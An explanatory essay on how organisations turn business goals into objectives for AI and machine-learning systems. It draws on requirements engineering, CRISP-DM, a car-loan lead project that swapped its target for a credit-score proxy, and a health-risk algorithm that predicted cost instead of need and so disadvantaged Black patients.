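# How use-case scoping sets the objectives of deployed AI systems

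## How a business goal becomes an instruction to an AI system

Use-case scoping means deciding what an AI system is for, what it will do, how people will judge it and who will oversee it. Most of this happens before deployment, and much of it before anyone has built or bought a system. An organisation begins with a loose aim, such as better sales leads or less wasted spending. A computer cannot act on an aim like that, so someone has to turn it into something narrower, such as a quantity to predict, a cut-off score or a page of written instructions. The system may then follow the narrower version exactly without achieving the original aim.

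Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, use hiring to illustrate the difficulty. An employer wants software to help it find "good" salespeople. Good might mean personable, but that is hard to define and harder to measure. Sales figures are easier to monitor, so the employer may define a good employee as one with high predicted sales, which turns hiring into a forecasting problem. In machine learning terms, sales are now the target variable, the quantity that a model learns to predict. They are also a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of one they have not measured.

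### From goal to oversight

An employer that took this route would have roughly seven things to settle, and different people would usually settle them.

| Step | In the hiring example | Who usually decides | Where the decision appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business goal | Earn more from the sales force | Executive | Strategy paper, budget request |
| Use case | Rank job applicants for recruiters | Executive or department head, with a business analyst | Business case, early project meetings |
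| Requirement | New hires turn out to be good employees | Department head, analyst, procurement officer | Requirements document, request for proposals |
| Specification | Score applicants by predicted sales, highest first | Data scientist or vendor | Design notes, statement of work |
| Acceptance criterion | Predictions reach an agreed accuracy on past employees' records | Procurement officer and vendor | Contract, test plan |
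| Live success metric | Sales per new hire after a year | Department head | Dashboard, payment terms |
| Oversight provision | Recruiters may overrule the ranking, and an auditor checks it yearly | Lawyers, compliance staff, procurement officer | Contract clauses, internal policy |

Several of these words have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech. A requirement is a condition in the world that the buyer wants the system to bring about or respect, and the buyer can state it without mentioning software. A specification describes what the system itself must do, such as predict a variable or follow an instruction. A specification error is a gap between the two that lets a system meet its specification and still miss the goal. A request for proposals is the document in which a buyer describes a need and invites vendors to bid. An acceptance criterion is a test the system must pass before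 the buyer accepts it or puts it to use. A success metric is the number the buyer uses to judge whether the deployed system works. An oversight provision is a term that gives people the power to review, correct, audit or stop the system.

The acceptance criterion and the later success metric need not measure the same thing. The employer in the table tests accuracy on old records and a year later counts sales per recruit. For products that use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) proposes narrowing this gap by deriving acceptance criteria from outcomes the business already cares about, such as how often the system resolves queries, the burden of cases it passes on, and the cost of support.

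Real organisations also divide the work less neatly than the table suggests. Vendors often help write the requirements they will later have to meet. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such vendor role, the forward-deployed engineer, who joins the customer's team, finds out what it needs and then delivers it. The data-analysis company Palantir pioneered the role, and AI companies have adopted it on a large scale. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a Deployment Company with more than $4 billion of initial investment, and in October Anthropic committed $100 million to training 10,000 such engineers by the end of 2027.

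Much can stay unsettled even when scoping goes fairly well, as in a project that Liu and colleagues reconstructed. One engineer spent four months delivering a system that turns plain-language questions into database queries for a customer inside a large enterprise. The researchers identified 17 core requirements in the project's records, plus six decisions that the customer had explicitly left open. One of the six was when to start and stop timing the system's responses. Because one acceptance criterion required nine in ten responses to arrive within 15 seconds, this decision partly determined what counted as passing. According to Liu and colleagues, an engineer in this position records the ambiguity, proceeds on a best guess, and returns to the open decision if the results are disappointing.

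The other two criteria were at least 60% accuracy on Spider, a public benchmark, and no more than 10% invalid queries on questions from the customer's real workload. When the researchers had AI agents attempt the same delivery, one agent's system scored about 76% on Spider but produced invalid queries for 13 of the 100 real questions. A buyer whose contract included only the benchmark criterion would have had to accept that system.

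### Zave and Jackson's formula

Engineers knew long before the current wave of AI that a program can work perfectly and still disappoint. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system should achieve, has a compact way of putting this. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering":

K, S ⊢ R

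In the formula K, S ⊢ R, R is the set of requirements and S is the specification. K is the set of domain assumptions, the beliefs about the world that must be true for a system that meets the specification to satisfy the requirements. The sign ⊢ means that R follows from K and S together, with no further knowledge of the world. Zave has since described the environment as "the only thing" that matters in requirements, meaning that a customer's wishes concern the world around the machine.

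*Terminology*, a set of course definitions taken from the 1997 paper, separates R, S and K by grammatical mood. R and S are in the optative, the mood of wishes, because they describe what the machine should bring about. K is in the indicative, the mood of fact. People in a project meeting can easily miss the distinction and treat "sales figures show who is good" as part of the plan, when it is a claim that somebody could check.

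In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) gives the example of a lift whose customer wants the car to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button. The controlling computer can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor, so the rest depends on facts about the shaft. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification "switch the motor off when the sensor comes on" therefore brings the car to rest a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

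Suppose the brakes wear, and the car travels 12 inches after the motor stops. The computer does exactly what it did before, but the car stops 3.75 inches too high. S still holds, but K is now false and R fails. Testing the software against its specification would not reveal the problem, because the software still meets that specification. A false K only removes the guarantee that R holds, so with a different fault the car might still stop level by luck.

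Zave and Jackson set five strict conditions for finishing the scoping work, which Jureta (2015) quotes in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. The customer must have accepted every requirement (R), and the requirements together must express everything the customer wants from the project. Somebody must have checked that each domain assumption (K) is true. The specification (S) may refer only to events and states that the machine shares with its surroundings, and never to the future. There must be a proof that K and S yield R. Finally, K and S must be consistent with each other, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, which would make the proof worthless.

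The conditions require a formal proof, but the checks on R and K are, in Zave and Jackson's word, informal. Someone therefore has to examine the real world to find out whether the proof applies to it. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) treats R as the problem and the pair of K and S as its solution. On that reading, a vendor whose software meets S has delivered only half of the solution if nobody has checked K.

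The hiring example fits the formula directly:

- R: the people the firm hires are good employees.
- S: the system ranks applicants by predicted sales.
- K: sales figures reflect good work.

If K is true, a ranking that forecasts sales well will tend to put good employees near the top. But suppose the firm's managers give the richest districts to people they already like. One salesperson inherits a district that sells $900,000 a year with little effort, while another takes over a poor district and raises its sales from $400,000 to $600,000. The first still has much higher recorded sales. A model trained on such records learns, in part, what sort of person gets a rich district. Its forecasts may be excellent because the managers will keep assigning districts the same way, so S holds while R fails, as in the lift example.

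The usual accuracy test would not catch this. Passi and Barocas point out that a model's test data normally come from the same process as its training data, so if both contain the same error, the score measures how well the model predicts the label rather than the true outcome. In their example, arrests often serve as a proxy for crime, although they are a racially biased record of it. The choice of target variable can also be unfair when the measurement is sound, because the quality the employer picks may be unevenly distributed across the population or harder to predict for some groups than for others.

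K must also be true once the system is in use. Jackson notes that a new machine changes its surroundings, and that its effects on human habits are notoriously hard to predict. For example, sales figures might reflect good work fairly well until staff learn that the firm now judges everything by them.

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to machine learning and distinguishes three ways to deal with a faulty domain assumption: changing the specification (S), changing the requirement (R) and restating the domain assumptions (K). The employer could change S and predict each person's sales relative to the district average. It could change R and admit that it wants revenue, which would remove the need for the doubtful assumption. Or it could narrow K and use the ranking only where new staff will get comparable districts. A data scientist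 working alone has the authority to make perhaps one of these decisions.

The formula has to be loosened to fit a learned system, because no one can prove that a statistical model will satisfy a requirement, and no one writes down its behaviour line by line. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports a proposal by the researcher Berry that the specification of such a system consists of the measures for evaluating it, the acceptable values of those measures, and the information about the context that justifies them. Evidence then replaces proof, and it covers only the conditions that somebody thought to try. Bennaceur and colleagues ran a simulated car-braking system through varied street scenes and found that it failed to brake properly for some children, whose apparent size was small, and in some bad weather. They consider such failures to be expected,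 and think the useful response is to ask which of K, S and R was wrong.

### Four ways of setting an objective

When people talk about "telling" a deployed AI system what to pursue, they can mean at least four different things, each of which goes wrong in a different way.

The most literal is the training target. In ordinary supervised training a developer collects past examples, each with its correct answer, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its predictions come close to the answers. For the hiring model, let xᵢ be what the firm knew about employee i at the time of application, yᵢ that employee's later sales, and f the model with parameters θ. Training looks for the θ that makes the average penalty as small as it can:

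(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of past employees and ℓ is a penalty for error, such as the squared difference between predicted and actual sales. This is optimisation in the mathematical sense. The requirement itself does not appear in the expression, so what the employer meant by "good" affects the search only through y, x and ℓ.

A decision threshold applies to the model's output. A hospital with a model that estimates how likely a patient is to need extra care must still decide how high the estimate has to be before it offers the patient a place in a care programme. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) separate the prediction task, which links the input data to a target variable, from the wider problem formulation, which includes how predictions turn into decisions. They mention that data scientists may choose such a threshold together with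 clinicians.

If the estimates are accurate probabilities, and the hospital assigns a loss of a to a needless place and b to a missed patient, its expected loss is lowest when it offers a place to everyone with an estimate above a/(a + b). A hospital that thinks a missed patient is four times as bad as a needless place should set the cut-off at 0.2, and one that thinks they are equally bad should set it at 0.5. But a and b are judgements about patients and money that training the model does not supply, so two hospitals with identical models can pursue noticeably different policies.

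Organisations usually give a language model its goal in writing. The system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a deploying organisation gives the model, and our employer's might read, "Rank these applicants by how well they would do in our sales team." The model receives the prompt as text, along with the applications, and its parameters do not change. No program computes how far the ranking falls short of what the employer meant and then corrects for it. The model's readiness to follow instructions comes from optimisation that its developer did earlier, with other examples and other aims. If the employer then trains the model on its own records, it sets a training target in addition to the prompt.

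The remaining way is a metric or a payment that steers the people who configure the system. Suppose that the vendor's fee depends on sales per new hire. The vendor's staff will try another cut-off, reword the prompt or swap one model for another, and keep whatever raises the number. This is a search of a sort, and incentives can make it an intense one, but people carry it out, and they can also raise the number by means that the buyer never had in mind, such as steering new hires into the rich districts. The software itself may contain no trace of the metric. (A developer can also feed such a metric back into the model through reinforcement learning, which adjusts parameters to earn a higher reward. The metric has then become a training target, though not one of the ordinary supervised kind.)

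Of the four, ordinary supervised training optimises only the training target. Most deployed systems combine several of the four, so a complaint that "the AI optimised the wrong thing" may be about a cut-off that a committee chose or a fee that a procurement officer agreed to, and retraining the model would fix neither.

### The "business understanding" step of CRISP-DM

The standard manuals are a natural place to look for how to get from the goal to the target variable. The best known is CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining. Data mining is an older name for searching large collections of data for useful patterns. DaimlerChrysler and the technology companies SPSS and NCR conceived CRISP-DM in 1996 and developed it with European Commission funding. Buyers were already citing it in requests for proposals by the time Chapman, Clinton and colleagues published the full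 guide, *CRISP-DM 1.0*, in 2000.

The first of the process's six phases, "business understanding", is essentially a scoping exercise with four tasks: determine the business objectives, assess the situation, determine the data mining goals and produce a project plan. Much of the advice is sound. Chapman and colleagues warn that analysts who skip the objectives may spend great effort "producing the right answers to the wrong questions". They want business and technical success criteria recorded separately, along with the name of the person who will judge any subjective criterion. They also ask for the equivalent of K, a list of the assumptions about the business that the project cannot check, especially those on which the validity of the results depends.

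For the translation itself, they mainly give an example. The business goal is "Increase catalog sales to existing customers." The data mining goal is to predict how many widgets a customer will buy, given three years of purchases, some demographic facts and the price. A forecast of purchases does not increase them by itself. The firm has to act on it, say by mailing catalogues to the customers with the highest forecasts, and that raises sales only if the mailing makes those customers buy more, since some would have bought anyway. In the modelling phase, the team calibrates parameters "to optimal values", but these are optimal for the forecast, not necessarily for sales. In a later evaluation phase, after the model is built, the team checks whether it achieves the business objectives.

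Passi and Barocas call this conversion "underspecified in the extreme", and newer methods do not specify it much better. In *From Business Problems to AI Solutions*, Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues (2026) compared 18 published approaches, including CRISP-DM, across seven stages from framing the problem to planning deployment. None of the 18 gave strong guidance on choosing the machine-learning task, meaning whether to predict a category, a quantity, a date or something else, and only four gave partial guidance. CRISP-DM got the lowest rating both on that stage and on the one before it, where a goal becomes a specific question or decision. The ratings cover written guidance, so they do not show how well experienced teams manage without it.

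The manuals leave a wide choice open. For a company that wants to lose fewer customers, Trabelsi and colleagues list four formulations: predict who will leave, predict when they will leave, sort customers into segments, or recommend actions that might keep them. Each needs different data. Predicting who will leave requires records of past departures and is quite feasible, but it tells the company only which customers are likely to leave. Recommending actions comes closest to the goal but requires feedback on what earlier actions achieved, which few companies are likely to have.

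The data a company already has tends to determine what its system is built to predict. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they built target variables largely from available data. They weighed how valid a candidate variable was against how simple and predictable it was, whether it would work in other settings, and what resources it needed. When a candidate failed on one of these criteria, they might swap it for another. A team at a car-loan data company made such a swap when too few dealers would share their lending decisions.

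## How a car-loan company redefined lead quality as a credit score

The company, which Passi and Barocas give the pseudonym CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan and had bad credit or very little credit history. People looking for a loan filled in an online form, and CarCorp passed on their name, address, job and mortgage, and sometimes the make of car they wanted. Each such record is called a lead. Few dealers have the money and technical skill to collect leads themselves, so they buy them. CarCorp handled close to two million leads in 2017.

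CarCorp belonged to a multi-billion-dollar American e-commerce and media group. Samir Passi worked there from June to November 2017 as a data scientist on the central team that served the group's companies. His fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes from across the group, only some of which concern CarCorp. Staff knew about the research and could opt out. The job let Passi sit in on ordinary meetings, but Passi and Jackson (2018) report in *Trust in Data Science* that business staff hesitated to criticise the data scientists in front of him because he was one of them, saying things like "your team did its best". The record may therefore understate how unhappy they were. Passi and Barocas chose the CarCorp project because it showed the work of formulating the problem especially clearly, though they saw similar dynamics in several other projects.

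### From keeping dealers to a score above 500

CarCorp wanted its dealers to keep buying leads. Brian, a project manager, argued that better leads would keep them buying, so he asked the data scientists to help "improve the quality" of leads. The company had no settled definition of quality. Some colleagues looked at a person's salary, and others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and the business team narrowed this to whether the person could get financing. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so one dealer's good lead could be useless to another. The task became matching leads to dealers by predicting which dealer was most likely to finance each lead.

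A model can learn this only from records of what dealers decided, and CarCorp had few. Most dealers did not share their decisions because they had little to gain. The data scientists told the business team to start collecting the missing data. In the meantime, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had.

They settled on credit scores, which weigh heavily in loan approvals. About 100,000 leads, roughly one in ten, came with an approximate score, and CarCorp could better predict who would get financing when it added that score to its other facts about a person. If the data scientists could predict scores for the remaining 90%, they could use a high predicted score in place of a dealer's approval.

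The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US federal law, barred CarCorp from getting a person's exact credit score from a credit bureau without that person's explicit consent. Dealers get this consent when they arrange a loan, but CarCorp made no lending decisions, so people had no reason to give the company consent. It had to rely on self-reported scores from a few of its affiliates, or on scores that came with leads it bought from lending agencies. Both kinds came as ranges, and the ranges overlapped, so one affiliate might put a score of 490 in the range 476–525 while another put it in 451–500.

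Alex, the project's data scientist, began reconciling the bands. The business analysts then found a shortcut. Market analysis and, to some extent, word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. If only the 500 threshold mattered, Alex could put overlapping bands such as 376–425 and 401–450 into a single "below 500" class without reconciling them. The model now had to predict only whether a person scored above 500.

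The 476–525 band still caused trouble because it straddled the threshold. Someone in it might have scored 480 or 520, so Alex had no reliable label for them. A great many leads were in this band, including those just above the threshold, who were the most important to classify correctly. Alex tried several ways of separating the leads above the threshold from those below it, but accuracy was at best slightly better than chance. Free tax data by zip code did not help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but Alex could not tell whether it would help without having it, and nobody wanted to pay for data that might be useless. They decided against it based on the description on Experian's website. Two months later, the project stopped for lack of progress.

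Passi and Jackson evidently describe the same project under other pseudonyms, since the quotations and dates match, but they report a much better figure. The data scientist raised accuracy to 76% by deleting every lead with a score between 476 and 525. "Accuracy" here meant the share of leads flagged as above 500 that actually were. Passi and Jackson compare this with a chance level of 50%, but the accuracy of random flagging would equal the share of remaining leads above 500, which need not be half. The deletion also made the test easier than the real task, because people with scores near 500 would have kept applying.

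### What each substitution assumed

Passi and Barocas call the result a "chain of proxies." The company used the credit score as a proxy for a dealer's decision, that decision as a proxy for whether a lead could get financing, and the ability to get financing as a proxy for quality. In Zave and Jackson's formula, each substitution added a domain assumption.

| Aim | Replacement | What had to be true |
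|---|---|---|
| Keep dealers as customers | Improve the leads | Dealers leave because of poor leads, and not mainly over price, for example |
| Improve the leads | Find leads a given dealer would finance | Dealers value a lead mainly for whether they can finance it |
| Find leads a given dealer would finance | Find leads with a high credit score | Dealers decide largely by credit score, and in much the same way |
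| Find leads with a high credit score | Find scores above 500 | The same line suits every dealer, and differences on either side of it matter little |

Some of these assumptions had support. CarCorp's predictions had improved, which was evidence that credit scores mattered to dealers, and the choice of 500 was based on market research. Colleagues also caught at least one bad assumption before it did harm. The data scientist had noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month, assumed this was noise in the data and wanted to fix it. The director of data science and the chief technology officer told him to leave the data alone, because someone with a good salary may still have debts or a past bankruptcy.

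A model can predict a proxy perfectly and still make many bad recommendations, as an invented example shows. Suppose CarCorp has 1,000 leads, and dealers would finance 300 of them. Of the 1,000 leads, 400 have credit scores above 500, and dealers would finance 240 of those 400. A model that correctly classifies every lead as above 500 or not gets 100% on its accuracy test. But dealers would finance only 60% of the leads it recommends, and it misses 60 people with lower scores whom dealers would have financed.

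This is still twice the 30% that picking leads at random would give, so the proxy is useful. But because the model already predicts its target perfectly, the remaining errors come from the choice of target, and improving the model can't remove them.

An imperfect model adds its own errors to those of the credit-score cutoff. Suppose the model flags 400 leads as scoring above 500, and 304 of them (76%) actually do. If its mistakes are unrelated to whom dealers would finance, about 182 of those 304 are good leads, as are about 10 of the other 96. The total is about 192 good leads, or 48% of what the model recommends.

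There was also a reason to doubt that CarCorp could predict credit scores at all. Ron, a business analyst, explained that two people could have the same age, income and housing payment and "wildly different credit scores". That was why the company wanted the scores. But a model that sees only age, income and housing payment will give those two people the same prediction. The scores were valuable largely because they contained information that the rest of the lead did not, which also made the rest of the lead a poor basis for predicting them. (A predicted score might still have helped a little, since CarCorp presumably had more score ranges to learn from than dealer decisions.)

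The substitutions mattered to borrowers too. Under the matching plan, nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer, whereas under the cut-off, people with credit scores below 500 might never reach one. Passi and Barocas do not conclude that matching was fairer. It would have reproduced dealers' past preferences, including any biases, while the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people unlike those they had financed before. The staff did not openly debate these effects, and cost and available data had far more influence on what they chose to predict.

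### How the staff explained the failure

Alex blamed the data, but Ron blamed the problem itself and thought the business team had perhaps expected "magic" from data science. He said people with good credit are alike because they pay their bills on time and have a steady income, while people can have bad credit for "literally thousands of reasons", such as gambling or divorce, that CarCorp had no way of recording. He believed a model could tell someone with a score of 750 from someone with 450, but nearly all of CarCorp's leads had scores between about 300 and 600.

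This reasonably explains why the model could not find scores above 500, but not why CarCorp could not send its dealers better leads, which is what Brian had asked for. Passi and Barocas point out that Ron was describing the failure in terms of the project's last formulation rather than its original business goal.

The accounting paper *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) defines surrogation as the tendency of managers to lose sight of what a measure represents and to act as though the measure were the thing itself. Ron fits this definition only partly. In an interview on the same day, he also defined lead quality as how likely someone was to buy or be able to finance a car, so he had not forgotten the wider aim, even though he judged the project by a proxy, the credit score.

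The director of data science had wanted a pilot to see whether lenders found the leads any better. This would have tested the model against something close to the original aim, regardless of how well it predicted credit scores. According to Passi and Jackson, the business team did not trust the model enough even for a pilot. They disliked its accuracy figures and wanted to know why it made particular decisions, but they had been given a slide presentation and overwhelming formulas. The data scientist had used a neural network, whose individual decisions are hard to explain, and thought understanding them was "not that important". Without a pilot, nobody found out whether dealers would have preferred the leads.

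### Making do with the data at hand

It is hard to know how typical CarCorp was, because teams seldom publish accounts of changing what their projects predict. Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues (2025) reviewed four such accounts in *Tempo*, including the one about CarCorp, and knew of few others. They suspect that researchers have little incentive to publish problem formulations that did not work.

In late 2023, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed data scientists in education and healthcare, whom they found through their own professional networks. In interviews of about an hour, each participant described a past project and then worked through a hypothetical one. Guerdan and colleagues call what they found bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for making do with whatever materials are at hand.

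The participants were often flexible about validity, meaning whether the target captures the intended concept, but strict about predictive performance. One refused to go ahead with any model whose AUROC was below 0.7. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that it is easier to be strict about predictive performance because one number can summarize it, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

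The participants had several ways of changing a target that fell short. One, who was modelling complications of diabetes, switched from predicting heart problems to predicting kidney problems because heart problems were hard to predict. Kidney problems were easier, but perhaps only because the model's inputs were closely related to how that outcome was defined. Another participant combined two measures to estimate students' "academic work ethic", predicting school grades from standardised test scores and treating lower grades than predicted as a sign of poor work ethic. A third wanted to measure reading ability but had proper test results from only a small fraction of schools, so they used pupils' behaviour in an early online lesson as a substitute and checked it against the available results. Guerdan and colleagues call this bridging.

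Other teams borrowed a formulation from earlier work or refined the one they had. One team built an essay-scoring tool using the standard measure of accuracy in its field, but the resulting model almost never awarded the top mark of six, and some students submitted 30 or more attempts trying to get it. In veterinary medicine, a data scientist and a vet revised their definition of a disease 20 to 30 times and accepted that about 10% of cases would still be mislabeled.

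These interviews broadly support the CarCorp account. Guerdan and colleagues classify CarCorp's change of target as swapping, and the habit of compromising on validity appears in two quite different fields. But none of the participants worked in finance, and they described their own projects from memory. The agreement is also not wholly independent, because the researchers set out to build on Passi and Barocas.

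CarCorp's project ended because its model did badly on its proxy, whereas another participant's project was abandoned even though its model did well. That model flagged patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. But somebody checked a domain assumption behind it and found that only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results, while the clinic meant to use the model on everybody. The team gave up the project because they could find no way around this.

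### Is it wrong to fit the problem to the data?

Many data scientists would say that CarCorp's staff did nothing unusual or improper. You cannot train a model on records that do not exist, or know what a dataset can predict until you try. Passi and Barocas largely agree. They regard every translation of a goal into a prediction task as imperfect and partial, and say they are not criticising the staff for failing to find a perfect one.

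Revising can also prevent a lot of wasted effort, as in a hospital project by Sivaraman and colleagues. The team wanted to predict which patients receiving care at home would be back in hospital within 30 days. An early model had an AUROC of 58.5%. A pharmacy expert saw that a history of heart failure, kidney disease or cancer predicted readmission about as well, and said that this would surprise nobody. The expert suggested looking for preventable causes within each disease. The team tried a model for kidney patients only, but it scored 51%, probably because just 1,849 patients qualified, so they moved on to other questions. They had still not found a workable formulation, but they had ruled some out before committing to any. The experts also kept asking what a clinician would do with the prediction, which helped the team keep its purpose in mind.

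A team that is free to change the question can choose one that makes its model look good. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be almost 100% accurate, largely because so few posts do. If the task is to predict how many reposts each post gets, a model built on the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A team that tried both could publish only the first result. At CarCorp, deleting the leads with credit scores around 500 similarly raised the accuracy figure.

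Hofman and colleagues want teams to write down the outcome, the data and the success metric before training a model, and to declare any changes before the final test. They tried this with six PhD students. One had planned to fill in missing values with the average and later decided the most common value would be better, but kept the average because of the plan. Guerdan and colleagues object that asking data scientists to commit in advance is like "blindfolding the bricoleur". That seems too harsh, since the procedure allows changes as long as the team reports them.

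Guerdan and colleagues propose that teams agree on minimum standards for each criterion before they start. They want to prevent "standard erosion", in which a team demands a little less of its target with every revision. I find this approach more convincing than a fixed plan or complete freedom, as long as at least one standard refers to the original goal.

CarCorp could have judged a model by whether the dealers who did share their decisions financed at least half of the leads it sent them. Those few dealers might not have been typical, but the standard would have stayed the same when the model's target changed. On the invented figures, a model that perfectly predicted which side of 500 each score fell on would pass, with 60% of its leads financed. The model that was right about 76% of the scores it flagged would narrowly fail, with 48% financed.

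## Health-risk scores that predicted cost in place of need

CarCorp's model could not predict its proxy, so the company dropped it. Many American health systems relied on a model that predicted its proxy, cost, accurately, and that accuracy hid the fact that cost was the wrong proxy for need.

The health systems had places to fill in "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex health problems extra attention from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so a health system wants to offer places to the patients who would benefit most. This is hard to estimate because it requires comparing how each patient would fare with and without the programme. As Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, health systems simplify the task by assuming that the patients with the greatest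 needs will benefit most. A vendor can then sell them a forecast of need.

The model predicted a patient's total medical spending in the following year, rather than the patient's need for care. It used a year of the patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs but not race. Obermeyer and colleagues did not name the product, but PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, sold by the health services company Optum. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

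In Zave and Jackson's formula, the requirement (R) was that places go to the patients who would benefit most, and the specification (S) was to rank patients by predicted cost. This relied on the domain assumptions (K) that the sickest patients benefit most and that a patient's costs show how sick they are.

There were good reasons to choose cost. Sicker people receive more care on average. Insurers already record what they pay, whereas health has no single measure. The programmes were also partly meant to save money, and the most expensive patients seemed to offer the most savings. This vendor was not unusual. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used scores in 2016, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

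### Sicker patients at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their insurance claims and health records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all insured. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital sent background information to the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile and asked whether the programme would help.

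At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. A count of conditions is a rough measure, partly because patients who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. But test results also showed that Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the gap in long-term blood sugar implies a 30% difference in mortality.

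The researchers then simulated who would qualify if this gap disappeared. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally sick. Among patients who qualified automatically, the share who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That second figure is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a better model would achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance. The simulation also only replaced White patients with Black patients, so a very sick White patient with a low score stayed out of the program.

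### How an accurate forecast misranks patients

Suppose two patients each have five chronic conditions. The first lives near a good clinic, and her insurer spends $3,000 a year on each condition, or $15,000. The second works shifts and has a long bus ride to the nearest doctor, so she misses appointments. Her insurer spends $2,000 per condition, or $10,000. A third patient has four conditions and the same easy access to care as the first, and the insurer spends $12,000.

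A perfect cost model predicts costs of $15,000, $10,000 and $12,000 for three patients. If the programme has two places, they go to the first and third patients, although the second is sicker than the third. The second patient would need seven or eight conditions to get the same score as the first.

At the hospital, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including transport, demands from work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The problem probably extends well beyond one hospital. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) examined a national survey and found that,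 in the highest-spending group, Black people cost slightly more than White people but were considerably sicker.

The usual accuracy tests would have missed all this, because they compare predicted spending with actual spending. In the example, the second patient's prediction is exactly right. Splitting the test by race would not have helped either:

- At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.
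- In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059.

The model was close to fair by this test. Black patients cost more on average, at $8,442 a year against $7,540 for White patients, because they were sicker. These averages hid the lower spending on Black patients, which shows up only when comparing people who are equally ill.

Machine learning researchers often call the recorded value of a target variable its label. Obermeyer and colleagues call this kind of fault label choice bias, the difference between the prediction people would ideally want and the one they get by training a model on the label they have. Finding it requires comparing the scores with a different outcome, in this case illness.

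### Changing only the label

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, again excluding race. The models differed only in their target variable. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year.

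They tested the models on patients they had left out of the training data. The table shows what share of all costs and conditions came from the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Model's target variable | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
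| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. The proportion of Black patients varied far more than predictive performance, nearly doubling from the cost model to the chronic-conditions model. A buyer who looked only at predictive performance might have thought the choice of target was a minor technical matter.

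Doctors did little to correct the score, even though they had the patients' background information and a say in who enrolled. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score levels would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

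The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then replaced the model's cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

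The test used past records, so it does not show that any patient got better care. It also measured success by chronic conditions, which the new label was presumably designed to reflect. But the fix was easy, and the manufacturer evidently had the data to find the problem itself. Unlike CarCorp, which settled for credit scores because it lacked dealers' decisions, the manufacturer already had a better target available.

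### Was predicting cost a mistake?

Optum responded that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", NBC News reported in *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*. This description is fair, and forecasting cost is sensible. A health system that carries the financial risk for its patients has to know how much money to set aside. It can budget better from a forecast of what it will actually spend than from a forecast of chronic conditions, even if some patients will get less care than they need.

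*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost as a stand-in for need from those who want to find expensive patients to reduce spending. It recommends predicting an outcome other than cost when need matters most. The hospital used the score to decide who should get extra care, so the goal of reducing spending does not justify its use of cost.

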